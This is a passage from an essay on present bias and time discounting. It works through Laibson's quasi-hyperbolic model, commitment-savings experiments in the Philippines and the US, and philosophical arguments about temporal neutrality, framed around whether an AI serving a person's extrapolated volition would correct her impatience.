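Here u is the utility she gets in a period and δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. The new term, β, is an extra factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies all future utility. If β is 1, the model reduces to exponential discounting. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99 a year, a benefit next year has a weight of 0.594 and a benefit in ten years has a weight of 0.543. The first year of delay therefore reduces a benefit's weight by about 41 per cent, and each later year reduces it by only 1 per cent. The large drop is always between the current period and the next, even as time passes, which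 is why her plans reverse.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first analysed these preferences in 1968, to describe families. In their model, each generation cares about its descendants but puts an extra discount on all of them. *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* (Laibson 1996) applies the formula to one person. It treats the person's selves as players in a game, each of whom controls spending for one period and leaves the remaining money to the next.

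### Three hundred to spend

Suppose Ruth has 300 to spend over three periods, with no interest and no other income. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so the extra discount is the only discount. Her utility in each period is the natural logarithm of what she spends, so an extra unit of money adds less utility the more she is already spending.

The first self chooses c₁, c₂ and c₃ to maximise

ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃,

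where the three amounts add up to 300. An extra unit spent in any period adds that period's weight divided by the spending in it. At the best plan these additions are equal, so 1/c₁ = 0.5/c₂ = 0.5/c₃. The first self therefore wants to spend twice as much now as in either later period, which means 150, 75 and 75.

In the second period, the second self has 150, and the discount now applies only to the third period. She maximises ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃, which requires 1/c₂ = 0.5/c₃, so she spends 100 and leaves 50 for the third self.

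| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first self's plan | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| What happens | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| A planner who ignores β | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With 60 locked away until period 3 | 140 | 100 | 60 |

The first two selves disagree about whether to spend 75 or 100 in the second period, though neither lacks information. The first self could predict exactly what the second will do, and the second remembers the plan and the reasons for it. They also have the same β and get the same utility from any amount of money.

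A planner who ignored β would spend 100 in each period. Although the first self plans to save, by her own reckoning this even split is worse than what actually happens (utility of 9.21 against 9.27), because it leaves her 50 less to spend. So an AI that deleted β from Ruth's preferences would overrule both selves about how much to spend in their own periods, rather than back the first against the second.

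However, all three selves would welcome a change in which the first self spends 140 and puts 60 where nobody can touch it until the third period. The second self still spends 100, and is pleased that the third will have 60 instead of 50. The first self gives up 10, but her utility rises slightly, to 9.29. She would not give up the 10 without the lock, because the second self would then inherit 160 and spend about 107 of it. Phelps and Pollak had found that every generation would likewise gain if all of them saved a little more. An AI could recommend a change like this without first deciding how much weight each self should have.

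### Who wants a lock

The "golden eggs" in Laibson's best-known paper on the subject (1997) come from the fable of the goose, which rewards a patient owner but is worth very little to one who cuts it open. An illiquid asset, one that is hard to turn into cash quickly, is like the goose. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) cites him for the idea that pension plans, mortgages and even overpaying tax in advance lock up savings in this way for many people in rich countries.

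If Ruth's first self could lock up any amount, she would put 75 out of reach until the third period and get exactly the plan she wants. She would give up as much as 8.70 of her 300 to do this. But this works only if nobody will lend against the locked money. Laibson imagines someone who hands all her assets to bank A, with instructions to pay them out slowly. Her later selves can use those future payments as security for a loan from bank B and spend the money early.

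For this reason he assumes that private commitment fails, and asks what a government could do instead. It could offer an account that requires notice, so that people choose each period's spending one period ahead. Such an account would hold Ruth's second self to 75. Or it could combine a penalty for overspending with extra interest for saving. He calculates that a 10 per cent penalty should come with 1.5 percentage points of extra interest. American retirement accounts at the time were close to this, with a 10 per cent penalty for early withdrawal and a tax advantage worth about 1.75 points.

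Whether Ruth would want a lock also depends on how she expects her second self to behave. If she is naive, like the simulated walker who gave in at the doughnut shop, she expects the second self to split the remaining 150 evenly, so a lock looks pointless to her. If she is sophisticated, she knows that the second self will spend two thirds of whatever is left. Without a lock, she still spends 150 first, because her problem reduces to maximising ln c₁ + ln(300 − c₁). (Utility functions other than the logarithm can give a different answer.) Both kinds of saver therefore spend 150, 100 and 50, and an AI that saw only their spending could not tell them apart, though only the sophisticated one would pay for a lock.

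Demand for locks also helps to distinguish between theories of why people choose more impatiently for today than for later, because only some of the theories that Ericson and Laibson compare predict it. Someone who takes cash now because promises are risky has no reason to restrict herself. Someone who misjudges long delays would, once she knew about the error, try to correct it rather than restrict herself. A person who finds temptation unpleasant might want the lock even if she would never have given in. So paying for a lock shows that a person wants to remove an option, but it does not quite prove that she would have used it.

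### The gap between saving and "should"

The economist Douglas Bernheim asked 1,209 randomly selected Americans aged 29 to 47 what percentage of their household income they thought they should be saving for retirement and what percentage they were saving. Laibson reports that the median gap was ten percentage points.

Laibson's model can produce a gap of about this size. With a β of 0.6, a δ of 0.99 and an interest rate of 4 per cent, his savers put away 13.3 per cent of their income. If the first self could bind herself and all the later ones to a single rate, she would choose 24.1 per cent. With these numbers every self would be better off at the higher rate, and the later selves would gain the most because they would inherit more. The first self would give up nine tenths of a year's income to have the government bring about the higher rate. That is less than 4 per cent of her lifetime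 wealth, close to the 3 per cent that Ruth would pay for her lock.

The match with the survey is weaker support than it looks, because Laibson chose 0.6 to reproduce the ten-point gap, though he notes that the figure also agrees with experiments on one-year delays. Ericson and Laibson, reviewing the field 22 years later, say only that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. They also list "How soon is 'now'?" among the open questions. Until that is answered, no single figure for β means very much, because a β of 0.6 that applies to everything after today would describe a very different person from one that applies to everything after this year.

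The survey answers are also hard to interpret. People may say they should save 15 per cent because they think that is the expected answer. Bernheim's question didn't commit them to saving more or ask what they would give up to reach the target. Even a sincere answer comes from someone thinking about saving in general, with no immediate temptation to spend, which is when a present-biased person is most patient.

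An AI that ignored what people said and looked only at their spending would make a different mistake. Laibson's savers value next year at 0.59 of this year and wish they saved nearly twice as much. But an economist who assumed exponential discounting would estimate a discount factor of 0.977 from their spending. She would conclude that they value the future about 2 per cent less for each year of delay and are content with what they save. Both descriptions fit the spending equally well, so an AI needs other evidence to choose between them, such as whether people will accept restrictions.

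### Saving out of next year's pay

If people are impatient only about the present, asking them for a sacrifice that starts later should help them save. In *Save more tomorrow* (2004), the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi describe a plan in which workers agree now to put part of their future pay rises into their retirement savings, and can leave at any time. Those who joined raised their average saving rate from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income over 40 months. Workers who did not join increased their saving less, or not at all, when their pay went up.

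Present bias explains well why people would join. Suppose that saving part of a pay rise lowers Ruth's utility by 8 units at the time and raises it by 10 later, and that β is 0.5. If she had to start today, she would count the loss in full and halve the gain, which gives −8 + 5 = −3, so she would refuse. If she could agree now to start next year, she would halve both, which gives −4 + 5 = 1, so she would agree.

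It explains less well why they stay. On the day of the pay rise the loss is immediate again, the sum is back to −3, and Ruth is free to leave. A present-biased person should leave then, but members typically stayed. They may have put off the paperwork, since the form is a nuisance today and the extra pay would come only at the end of the month. In that case the plan works because the later self is slow to undo what the far-sighted self signed up for, and it would be wrong to take that delay as agreement. Or members may have found that they didn't miss the money. Saving rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Workers also chose whether to join, so some of those who did may have been about to save more anyway.

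### Locked accounts in the Philippines

Ashraf and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids the problem of self-selection. They interviewed 1,777 current and former clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. The bank then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until a date they had chosen or until they had saved an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients had no financial reason to accept the restriction. A second group received the same sales visit, including the talk about goals and the importance of saving, but no offer of a locked account. A third group got no visit.

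Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked box to keep at home, and only the bank had the key. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday, and a fifth for education. Four were saving for a holiday, so locking money away can help people save for pleasure as well as for old age. Retirement is not among the listed goals.

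After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered SEED than among those the bank had left alone. This was an increase of 81 per cent on their earlier balances. The average includes the 72 per cent who turned the account down, and the researchers estimate that the effect on those who opened one was about four times as large. But the averages are imprecise. The 411 pesos is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference from the group that had only the sales visit is not significant. The result is firmer for the share of clients who increased their savings, which was 10 percentage points higher in the SEED group than in the group without a visit and nearly 6 points higher than in the group with the visit alone.

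Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit and still held the opening minimum of 100 pesos, or $2, at the end of the year. In the first year, 110 accounts reached the date when their owners could withdraw the money, and the owners of 109 left it in. This is weaker evidence that they preferred to save than it seems, because many of them must have been deciding whether to travel to the bank for a couple of dollars.

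The researchers could use the earlier interviews to check whether the clients who wanted a lock were the ones whose preferences reverse. They had asked people whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were more impatient about the present than about the future. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account than women who did not. Among men the difference was under 5 points and could easily have been chance. This is some of the best evidence that people who reverse their choices know it and want to be stopped, but it has two weaknesses. About 20 per cent of people reversed in the opposite direction, being patient now and impatient later, which suggests a good deal of noise in the answers. And the answers to similar questions about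 rice and ice cream did not predict who would open an account, even though the researchers had picked ice cream as an ideal temptation.

Some women may have wanted the account to protect their savings from other people. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, interviewed 92 per cent of the clients again after a year. Married women who had been offered the account had gained more say in household decisions, especially those who had started with less say than most. Their households had also bought more of the durable goods that women typically use. Sales staff remembered husbands trying to set the savings goal during the visit. But single women had been at least as keen on the account as married women, and women whose choices had reversed in the first interview were now more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers. The account probably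 helped both with pressure from others and with self-control. If Ruth asks an AI to lock her fund, it should consider that she may want to protect the money from someone else.

As far as the researchers could tell, the savings did not come from other accounts or borrowing, but they did not last. After two and a half years, the increase in savings at the bank had fallen from 81 per cent to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Even enthusiastic clients had not kept using the account after the first year. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the bank may need to keep visiting clients and helping them set new goals, which would not pay for itself with such small deposits.

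### Penalties that are too small

SEED restricted withdrawals but didn't require deposits. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account that required them, working with another bank on Mindanao and 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone got a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos. The bank then offered a random half of them an account with fixed instalments. Clients who missed instalments would pay a penalty to charity, and each client chose the amount in advance. The bank offered another quarter an account that restricted withdrawals, much like SEED, and offered the remaining quarter nothing more.

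The instalment account raised savings by 585 pesos, about four times the 148 pesos from the withdrawal lock. But only 27 per cent of people accepted it, and 55 per cent of those broke the contract and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage. John thinks most of the defaulters had chosen badly rather than had bad luck. Nearly all clients either stopped after the opening deposit or finished the plan, whereas illness and lost income would have stopped people at every stage. And 80 per cent had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

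Her explanation is that people know they have a problem but underestimate it. The three-period example shows how underestimating it does harm. Suppose Ruth's first self has spent 150 and signs a contract that fines the second self for spending more than 75. With a β of 0.5, the fine must be above about 8.30 to keep the second self to 75. If the first self believes that her β will be 0.8, she calculates that any fine above 0.93 will be enough, and agrees to a fine of 1. The second self pays the fine, spends about 99 and leaves a little under 50, so all three selves are worse off than they would have been without the contract.

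John's measure of self-knowledge combined reversed choices with people's own reports of how tempted they feel. Those who scored high were less likely to take the account, and less likely to default if they did. This makes the take-up figures hard to interpret. A person who refuses a weak lock may naively see no need for one, or she may know herself well enough to see that it won't work. An AI that let Ruth choose her own penalty would need to check her choice against her record, because the people who most need a large penalty may ask for a small one.

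### Automatic enrolment

Many employers now enrol new workers in a retirement plan without asking them first, though workers can opt out. In the United States these are usually 401(k) plans, in which the employer often adds to what the worker saves. Some employers also use automatic escalation, which raises the worker's saving rate every year unless she objects. It works like Save More Tomorrow, except that the worker does not have to sign up.

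Early research found that automatic enrolment greatly increased participation. But the gap narrows as other workers sign up for themselves. In a chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about a quarter of workers who had to sign up were in the plan after one month, 55 per cent after two months and 80 per cent after twenty. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) found that eight years after workers were hired, automatic enrolment had added only 4 to 5 per cent of first-year pay to their balances, or at most $2,500 for someone who started on $50,000.

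*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest reassessment. It covers nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They tracked how much workers saved, how much they lost by leaving before the employer's contributions were fully theirs, and how much they took out in cash when they left. The researchers then assumed that each worker would behave the same way in every later job, at firms with the same kind of plan.

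By the methods of the earliest studies, the policies would have raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income on average. With everything counted, the increase was 0.6 per cent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 per cent, escalation on top of it another 0.2, and the two together 0.8. Nine firms is a small sample, but the reasons for the shortfall appear in much larger ones:

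- Workers who had not been enrolled automatically raised their own saving rates over time and closed much of the gap.
- Many workers refused the escalation. In a wider group of 21 firms, 43 per cent accepted it on the first date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third.
- Many left before they had a full right to the employer's contributions. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about half of new employees have gone within three years.
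- People who left took out 42 per cent of the money in cash.

An earlier study by Benartzi and others had put acceptance of escalation at about 85 per cent. In most of its firms, though, the data ended before the first increase was due, so the researchers could count only the people who had opted out in advance. The high acceptance fits present bias, since a present-biased worker would accept an increase next year but object strongly to one this month. But some of the 85 per cent may not have noticed that an increase was coming. Acceptance also varies widely between plans, and was around 60 per cent at Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues recalculated their results with Vanguard's higher rates, the effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9 per cent of income and that of the two policies together to 1.1 per cent, still far below the early estimates.

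### Reading choices as votes

About 28 per cent of the Philippine clients chose a lock, more than half of American workers rejected higher saving when it was due to start, and people who changed jobs chose to spend 42 per cent of their balances. Each of these figures has at least one explanation other than a preference for spending, so counting these choices doesn't settle the conflict between Ruth the saver and Ruth the spender.

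Someone who stays in a savings plan through inertia has not necessarily chosen it, and the economist Taha Choukhmane argues that she may not be making a mistake either. In his model, as Choi and colleagues describe it, changing one's contribution costs $250 in time and trouble, workers change jobs often, and the employer's contributions become theirs only over two years. A new worker therefore has little reason to join the plan straight away, or to leave it if her employer has enrolled her. If she was not enrolled, she eventually joins because her claim on the employer's money grows. This fits the way unenrolled workers catch up, without assuming a self-control problem. In Choukhmane's sample of 46 plans, automatic enrolment stopped adding to the savings of those who stayed after their first year.

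Low income explains many of the refusals and withdrawals at least as well as present bias does. The households that Ashraf and colleagues studied had a median income of 350 pesos a day, or $7, and a family living on that may need all its savings when someone falls ill. American workers often cash out their accounts on leaving a job, when many of them have no wages coming in. The self who saved the money might well have wanted it spent then. Some workers don't choose to cash out, because the law lets employers close accounts of less than $1,000 when a worker leaves without saying where the money should go. An AI could test this explanation by offering a lock that opens in an emergency. SEED had such a clause for hospital bills, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, and nobody used it in the first six months. If Ruth turns down even this lock, fear of an emergency is probably not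 her reason.

She may also just be impatient. A person with a β of 1 and a low δ saves almost nothing, declines every lock on her savings and cashes out her retirement savings when she changes jobs, and she would make the same choices if asked a year ahead. Save More Tomorrow would not appeal to her, so the people who joined it cannot all be like this, though those who declined it might be.

Some of the evidence does favour present bias. The women whose answers reversed were the ones who wanted the SEED account, and neither inertia nor steady impatience would explain that. Choi and colleagues also cite a model by Beshears and others in which present bias explains both why American workers stay in a savings plan, since leaving is a nuisance today, and why the same people spend the money as soon as a change of job puts it within reach. Later work by the same group suggests that if people differ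 enough in how present-biased they are, the best system would keep a large part of their wealth completely out of reach until retirement.

That would suit the first self in the three-period example, who wants the second to have 75 rather than 100. But the recommendation depends on how the economist values the outcome, and so does Laibson's decision to call the higher saving rate "normative". Ruth's second self can accept all the same figures and still ask why her discount on next year should count as a defect.

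## Whether preferring the near future is an error to correct

Whether an AI acting on extrapolated volition should treat that discount as a defect depends on what Ruth would think of it after reflection. If she would stop discounting next year once she knew more and had thought harder, extrapolation removes the discount and nobody has to decide to delete it. If she would still discount next year, the AI can delete the discount only by overriding her.

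Early economists mostly thought the preference would disappear in someone who foresaw the future clearly. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* describes a rule that W. S. Jevons proposed in 1871. To get the most out of life, a person should spread her goods so that v × p × q is the same in every period. Here v is the pleasure that a little more would add, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the fraction of its force that a pleasure keeps when it is in the future. Jevons thought a being of "perfect good sense and foresight" would still allow for p but set q to 1. Arthur Pigou later blamed a q below 1 on a faulty "telescopic faculty", and Frank Ramsey blamed it on a weak imagination. If they were right, the "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's definition solves the problem, because Ruth at 40 only needs to picture a cold flat at 75 as vividly as she pictures the beach.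 But she might picture both perfectly and still prefer a smaller pleasure because it comes sooner, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be a mistake.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a benefit within a life does not in itself affect the benefit's importance. Sidgwick criticised Jeremy Bentham for counting the nearness of a pleasure as part of its value. He thought equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life was perhaps the most prominent element in the ordinary idea of rationality. The political philosopher John Rawls agreed and called neutrality "a feature of being rational". *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* also quotes Adam Smith, who imagined an impartial spectator watching a prudent man at work. The spectator does not feel the man's tiredness or appetites, so he sees the man's present and future at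 nearly the same distance.

Neutrality does not always favour saving. It counts against the fund if Ruth spends her forties cold and bored to be slightly more comfortable at 75. Neutrality also allows her to care about the shape of her life. Someone who believes a life is better if it improves over time can put the good things late and still be neutral, because she does so for the sake of the whole life.

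The simplest argument for neutrality is that a preference based on timing alone is arbitrary. Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who hates pain on Mondays. Pain feels the same to him every day, but he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. Most people think there is something wrong with him, presumably because the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer one pain to another. Defenders of neutrality think the difference between this year and next gives him no reason either.

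This argument assumes that preferences need reasons. David Hume denied that they do, at least for basic desires. Lowry and Peterson defend the milder view that some preferences are permissible even though no reason supports them. If an opera will be equally good this month and next, nothing seems wrong with going this month because it is sooner. Garfield's desire may even give him a reason. On some theories, getting what one wants is good in itself, so he is better off if his pain comes on a Tuesday.

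Podgorski concludes that the argument from arbitrariness works best for people who think that what is valuable doesn't depend much on what anyone desires. Extrapolated volition starts from a person's desires, so it can't easily use this argument. The AI can drop Garfield's preference if he would give it up after thinking about it, as he probably would, but it can't drop Ruth's merely because a philosopher finds it arbitrary.

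### Compensation within a life

Neutrality can require Ruth to make real sacrifices, so she may ask for a better justification. One justification compares neutrality with fairness between people. Utilitarians add up everyone's benefits and harms and choose the greatest total, no matter who gets what. Neutrality does the same across the years of a life, no matter when the benefits and harms come. Rawls accepted this reasoning for one person but rejected it for a society, because applying it there treats many people as if they were one.

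Robert Nozick explained that the two cases differ because compensation is automatic within a life but not between lives. If Ruth gives up a holiday and has a better old age, she gets something for her sacrifice. If she gives it up to improve a stranger's old age, she gets nothing unless the stranger repays her. Brink uses this to defend prudence against a question that Sidgwick raised. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's. Sidgwick saw that someone could equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a later one. Brink answers that the egoist himself gets the later pleasure.

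A critic can reply that Ruth at 41 never gets anything back, because only Ruth at 75 enjoys the money. Brink doubts that it makes sense to count compensation in this way. A momentary self does not last long enough to be repaid for anything. Longer stretches of a life do, but they overlap. Ruth from 40 to 45 and Ruth from 43 to 60 are both living through her 44th year, so there is no definite answer to who paid for what she gave up that year. He prefers to think of the present self as acting for the whole person, much as a few officials act for a nation. And if the periods of Ruth's life really were separate claimants, fairness would require some way of sharing between them, such as equal shares or priority for the worst years. It would not let whichever self is choosing take the most. (Derek Parfit's suggestion that weaker psychological ties justify caring less about a later self is a separate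 challenge.)

Compensation therefore supports neutrality, since it gives Ruth a reason to save whenever the later benefit is greater. But it also weakens the charge that discounting is unfair. If she overspends at 41, she is the one who will have less money at 75. She may have been foolish, but she has not taken anything from another person, and preventing harm to others is usually a better reason to interfere than preventing foolishness.

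### Paying to undo one's own plan

The consistency argument is meant to show that some ways of discounting fail by Ruth's own standards, without relying on any view about what is good for her. In the earlier example, she discounts hyperbolically and chooses between $50 on day 10 and $100 on day 14. If she starts with a ticket for the $50, she will pay up to $2.12 on day 0 to exchange it for a ticket for the $100, and up to $30 on day 10 to change back. A dealer who charges $1 for each trade leaves her with her original ticket and $2 less. Both her earlier and her later self would rather she had refused both trades.

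An exponential discounter never loses money like this, however steeply she discounts. If Ruth discounted at a constant 20 per cent a year, an AI that corrected only inconsistency would let her spend everything and be poor in old age.

The loss also depends on Ruth not foreseeing it. When Yudkowsky argued that non-exponential discounters are at war with their future selves, one reader replied that the present and future selves merely have different goals, and can bargain or bind themselves as other people do. If Ruth expects to reverse the first trade, she won't pay for it. She might instead pay for a way to prevent the reversal. Callender points out that the dealer also has to know when she will change her mind and what she will pay, and that most people can reasonably expect never to meet such a dealer.

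A more serious worry is that the argument also applies to ordinary changes of taste. If Ruth prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday, a dealer can sell her an apple for an orange and a fee, then reverse the trade the next day for another fee. Few people would call her change of taste irrational for that reason. The economist Robin Hanson took a similar position in an exchange with Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and had always thought of consistency over time as part of individual rationality. Hanson replied that such conflicts are unfortunate but not irrational, because two people can want different things without either being irrational, and the same is true of one person at two times.

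Someone objected that if people could easily bind their future selves, it would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Hanson answered that a slave owner would also like to shape a slave's preferences, and asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves. Another reply was that the selves could agree on compromise preferences that made both better off. Ruth's three selves did something like this in the savings example, when the first gave up 10 so that the third would have 60.

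Hanson's comparison fits the religious order well, since Ruth at 70 will have values that Ruth at 40 rejects. It fits the tickets less well, because Ruth can work out on day 0 exactly what she will do on day 10 from the way she already discounts. When two people have different tastes, one person's choices don't follow from the other's tastes in this way. Podgorski suggests that a person who discounts in a certain way might be committed to endorsing the same attitude at later dates. If so, Ruth would be endorsing a pattern that wastes her own money, which looks irrational.

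But a present-biased person would keep her own bias and remove it from all her later selves. In the savings example, the first self wanted the second to treat the last two periods equally, but the second favored her own period. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" therefore supports correcting most of the bias, but not the part that affects the current year. If the AI asked Ruth again every year, it would never correct any of the bias.

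Brink draws a more modest conclusion from instability, which he takes from Plato's *Protagoras*. A person judges in advance that an indulgence isn't worth its consequences, changes her mind when it is within reach, and regrets it afterwards. Calmer judgements before and after contradict her brief judgement in favour of the indulgence, which is evidence that she should not trust it. But most of a person's judgements can still be wrong. A miser, for example, might decide calmly every morning to eat nothing but porridge, enjoy one good dinner, and regret it for a week.

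### Whether exponential discounting is the standard

Many economists regard discounting at a constant rate as the rational standard and other patterns as mistakes. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the constant rate in 1937, called several of his assumptions arbitrary and denied that his model had anything to do with welfare. Constant discounting became a standard only after Strotz showed its connection with consistent planning. Callender argues that this connection is weaker than most people think, because experimenters usually test for something other than consistent planning.

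He uses three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy distinguished. Suppose that today Ruth is indifferent between $80 after one delay and $100 after a longer one. Each condition requires her to remain indifferent after a different change:

| Condition | Both rewards move a year later | She is asked a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Yes | No |
| Consistency | No | Yes |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes |

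Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third, so someone who fails stationarity must also fail consistency or invariance. Only a failure of consistency is a real change of mind. In most experiments, people answer questions about near and distant rewards on a single day, which tests only stationarity and can't show which other condition failed.

A person's choices can violate stationarity even if she never changes her mind. For example, a friend offers Ruth $80 now or $100 in a year. There is an even chance that the friend is completely reliable, and otherwise a 50 per cent chance each year that the friend goes bankrupt. The $100 has a 75 per cent chance of arriving, so it is worth $75 on average and Ruth takes the $80. She is also asked about $80 in one year or $100 in two. The chance that the friend is still solvent after two years is 62.5 per cent, so these are worth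 $60 and $62.50, and she prefers to wait for the $100. An experimenter would record a typical case of present bias. But if the friend is still solvent a year later, Ruth will trust the friend more and put the chance of surviving another year at five in six. The $100 will then be worth about $83 to her, so she will still prefer to wait.

Callender cites a study by Janssens and colleagues in rural Nigeria that tested all three conditions by asking the same people at two times. About 43 per cent failed consistency, but only about half of those also failed stationarity. More people failed invariance than failed either of the other two. People who failed consistency but not stationarity tended to be short of cash after unexpected falls in income, which gave many of them a good reason to change their plans.

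Callender reconstructs the best case for exponential discounting by combining the two arguments above. The threat of exploitation supports consistency, and the argument from arbitrariness supports invariance, since today's date should not matter in itself. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, which, with some technical assumptions, implies a constant discount rate. Callender rejects both arguments. If someone buys a bright orange car because she wanted one ten years ago, her consistency seems odd rather than rational. Invariance is difficult to defend because other things always change as time passes. People age, their lives are finite, and they know it. To find a preference about time alone, we would have to imagine someone for whom none of this was true, and it is not clear why that person's preferences should matter to us.

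He compares time with space. People pay to live far from a rubbish dump and close to a park, but nobody looks for a "pure" preference about distance in those choices, because people care about noise, smells and the drive. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, similarly call an abstract rate of time preference a "chimera", since people choose between particular satisfactions rather than amounts of utility.

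This is a good reason not to infer from a person's measured discount rate that they are irrational. People who face early death or unreliable meals may be right to discount steeply, and giving them pills to make them more patient would treat the wrong problem. But it is a weak defence of pure time preference. Sidgwick already allowed for risk and for changes in a person's capacity to enjoy things. If factors like these account for all of Ruth's impatience, she is temporally neutral and the AI has nothing to correct. Callender also accepts that a constant rate can be the right standard over short periods in which little changes, such as the night between setting an alarm and hearing it. Many ordinary lapses happen over periods like this.

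### One person today and 168 in a century

In 2008, Yudkowsky attacked pure time preference using examples about other people. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, he pointed out, clean water for a poor family this year matters 5 per cent more than clean water for a similar family next year. He thought this was plain discrimination. The effect also compounds. If each year of delay removes 5 per cent of the remaining weight, a harm a century away keeps 0.95^100 of its weight, or about 0.006. Since 1/0.95^100 is about 168.9, saving one person from torture today would justify the torture of 168 people in a hundred years. (With the formula 1/(1 + ρ)^k, the figure is about 131.) After 4,490 years, the number is a googol, or 10^100.

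Yudkowsky then applied the same 5 per cent rate to the past. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in 1600, 408 years before Yudkowsky wrote. At that rate, one life in 1600 is worth about 1.2 billion lives today (1/0.95^408). Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who would not burn that many people alive today to save Bruno does not really have a 5 per cent discount rate.

The calculation about Bruno is a weaker argument than the one about the next century. It works against someone who thinks that earlier events always matter more. But a person who discounts outwards from the present would give Bruno less weight than people alive now, just as she gives less to people in 2108, so she can refuse to burn anyone for Bruno's sake without contradicting herself. Yudkowsky wanted to show readers how a discount rate looks to people whose interests it discounts, and the calculation does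 that well.

The forward sum is a strong objection to discounting other people's suffering. The 168 victims are separate people who gain nothing from the rescue. At the same rate, Ruth at 40 would accept about six hours of pain at 75 to avoid one hour now. That may be foolish, but she both avoids the one hour and suffers the six, so she is not discriminating against anyone else. The ratio is also much smaller within a life, only 13 to 1 even over the 50 years from 40 to 90. Someone can consistently agree with Yudkowsky about the clean water and still prefer her own pleasures early.

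Some of his readers defended discounting. One argued that a 5 per cent rate can't be absurd, because people's lending and borrowing shows that they apply it to themselves. But interest rates also reflect risk and the returns on other investments, which Yudkowsky had set aside at the start, and a person's willingness to discount her own future doesn't entitle her to discount anyone else's. Another pointed out that without discounting, the benefits of an endless future can add up to infinity, which makes plans impossible to compare. This is a problem when planning for all future generations, but not for Ruth, whose life will end.

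Hanson objected that we can help the dead without a time machine, because many of them wanted to be remembered and revered, and we could do that now. We do very little of it, which suggests that people care less about those who are distant in time. This is evidence about the preferences an extrapolation would have to start from, though it doesn't show that people are right to have them. Yudkowsky's calculations don't show that everyone would lose the preference for people nearer in time on reflection.

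Yudkowsky also worried that AI designers might build a discount or a cut-off into the system's own goals. An AI that ignored everything after a thousand years would have no reason to avoid blowing up the galaxy in year 1,001. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested to him that an AI with a 5 per cent discount rate would have an enormous incentive to look for time travel, since the past would be worth so much more than the present. Neither problem arises if the AI merely respects Ruth's wish to have her own pleasures early, because her discount applies to her own life and the AI has no reason to apply it to anyone else's.

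### Relief that the pain is over

People who think we should care equally about this year and next often reject the same neutrality between past and future. Parfit asks us to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. A nurse says we either had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday or will have a one-hour operation, also without anaesthetic, later today. Most people hope they had the ten-hour operation, even though their lives would then contain nine more hours of agony. They are biased toward the future, meaning that they care more about pain to come than about pain that is over. To many people this attitude seems required as well as permissible. Podgorski remarks that it would be bizarre to shrug on learning that the operation was still to come.

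This case is a hard test for neutrality, because if position in time alone gives no reason to care more about one pain than another, the patient's relief that the pain is over is arbitrary. Philosophers have looked to theories of time for a relevant difference between past and future, without much success. If only the present exists, for instance, past and future pains are equally unreal.

Brink accepts the consequence and argues that the relief is probably a mistake. It is unstable, because the same person prefers the one-hour operation both before going into hospital and after leaving. It is also limited in scope. Someone who can't remember last night's office party would gladly accept a small embarrassment tomorrow if it meant she had not disgraced herself there. And a father who hears that his daughter is dying in pain abroad feels no better when he learns she has already died. Brink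 adds that the hospital case is unfair, because the patient can dread the coming hour but can't remember the ten. He admits he is not sure these points are enough. The dread could explain some of the preference, but the dread would have to be very bad to outweigh nine hours of surgery.

Bias toward the future can also affect what people do. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) describes Victoria, who gives past pleasures and pains a fifth of the weight of future ones. She has a free hour to sunbathe or mow the lawn. Sunbathing would give her 10 units of pleasure, while mowing is unpleasant (−10) but would leave her with a tidy lawn (15). Beforehand, sunbathing is worth 10 to her and mowing 5, so she sunbathes. Afterwards she divides the pleasure and the pain by five but still values the lawn at 15. Sunbathing is now worth 2 and mowing would have been worth 13, so she regrets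 her choice, although the afternoon went as she expected. Later she volunteers for five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank, which she considers her fair share. When she finishes, those hours weigh only as much as one future hour, and she starts to wonder whether she has done enough.

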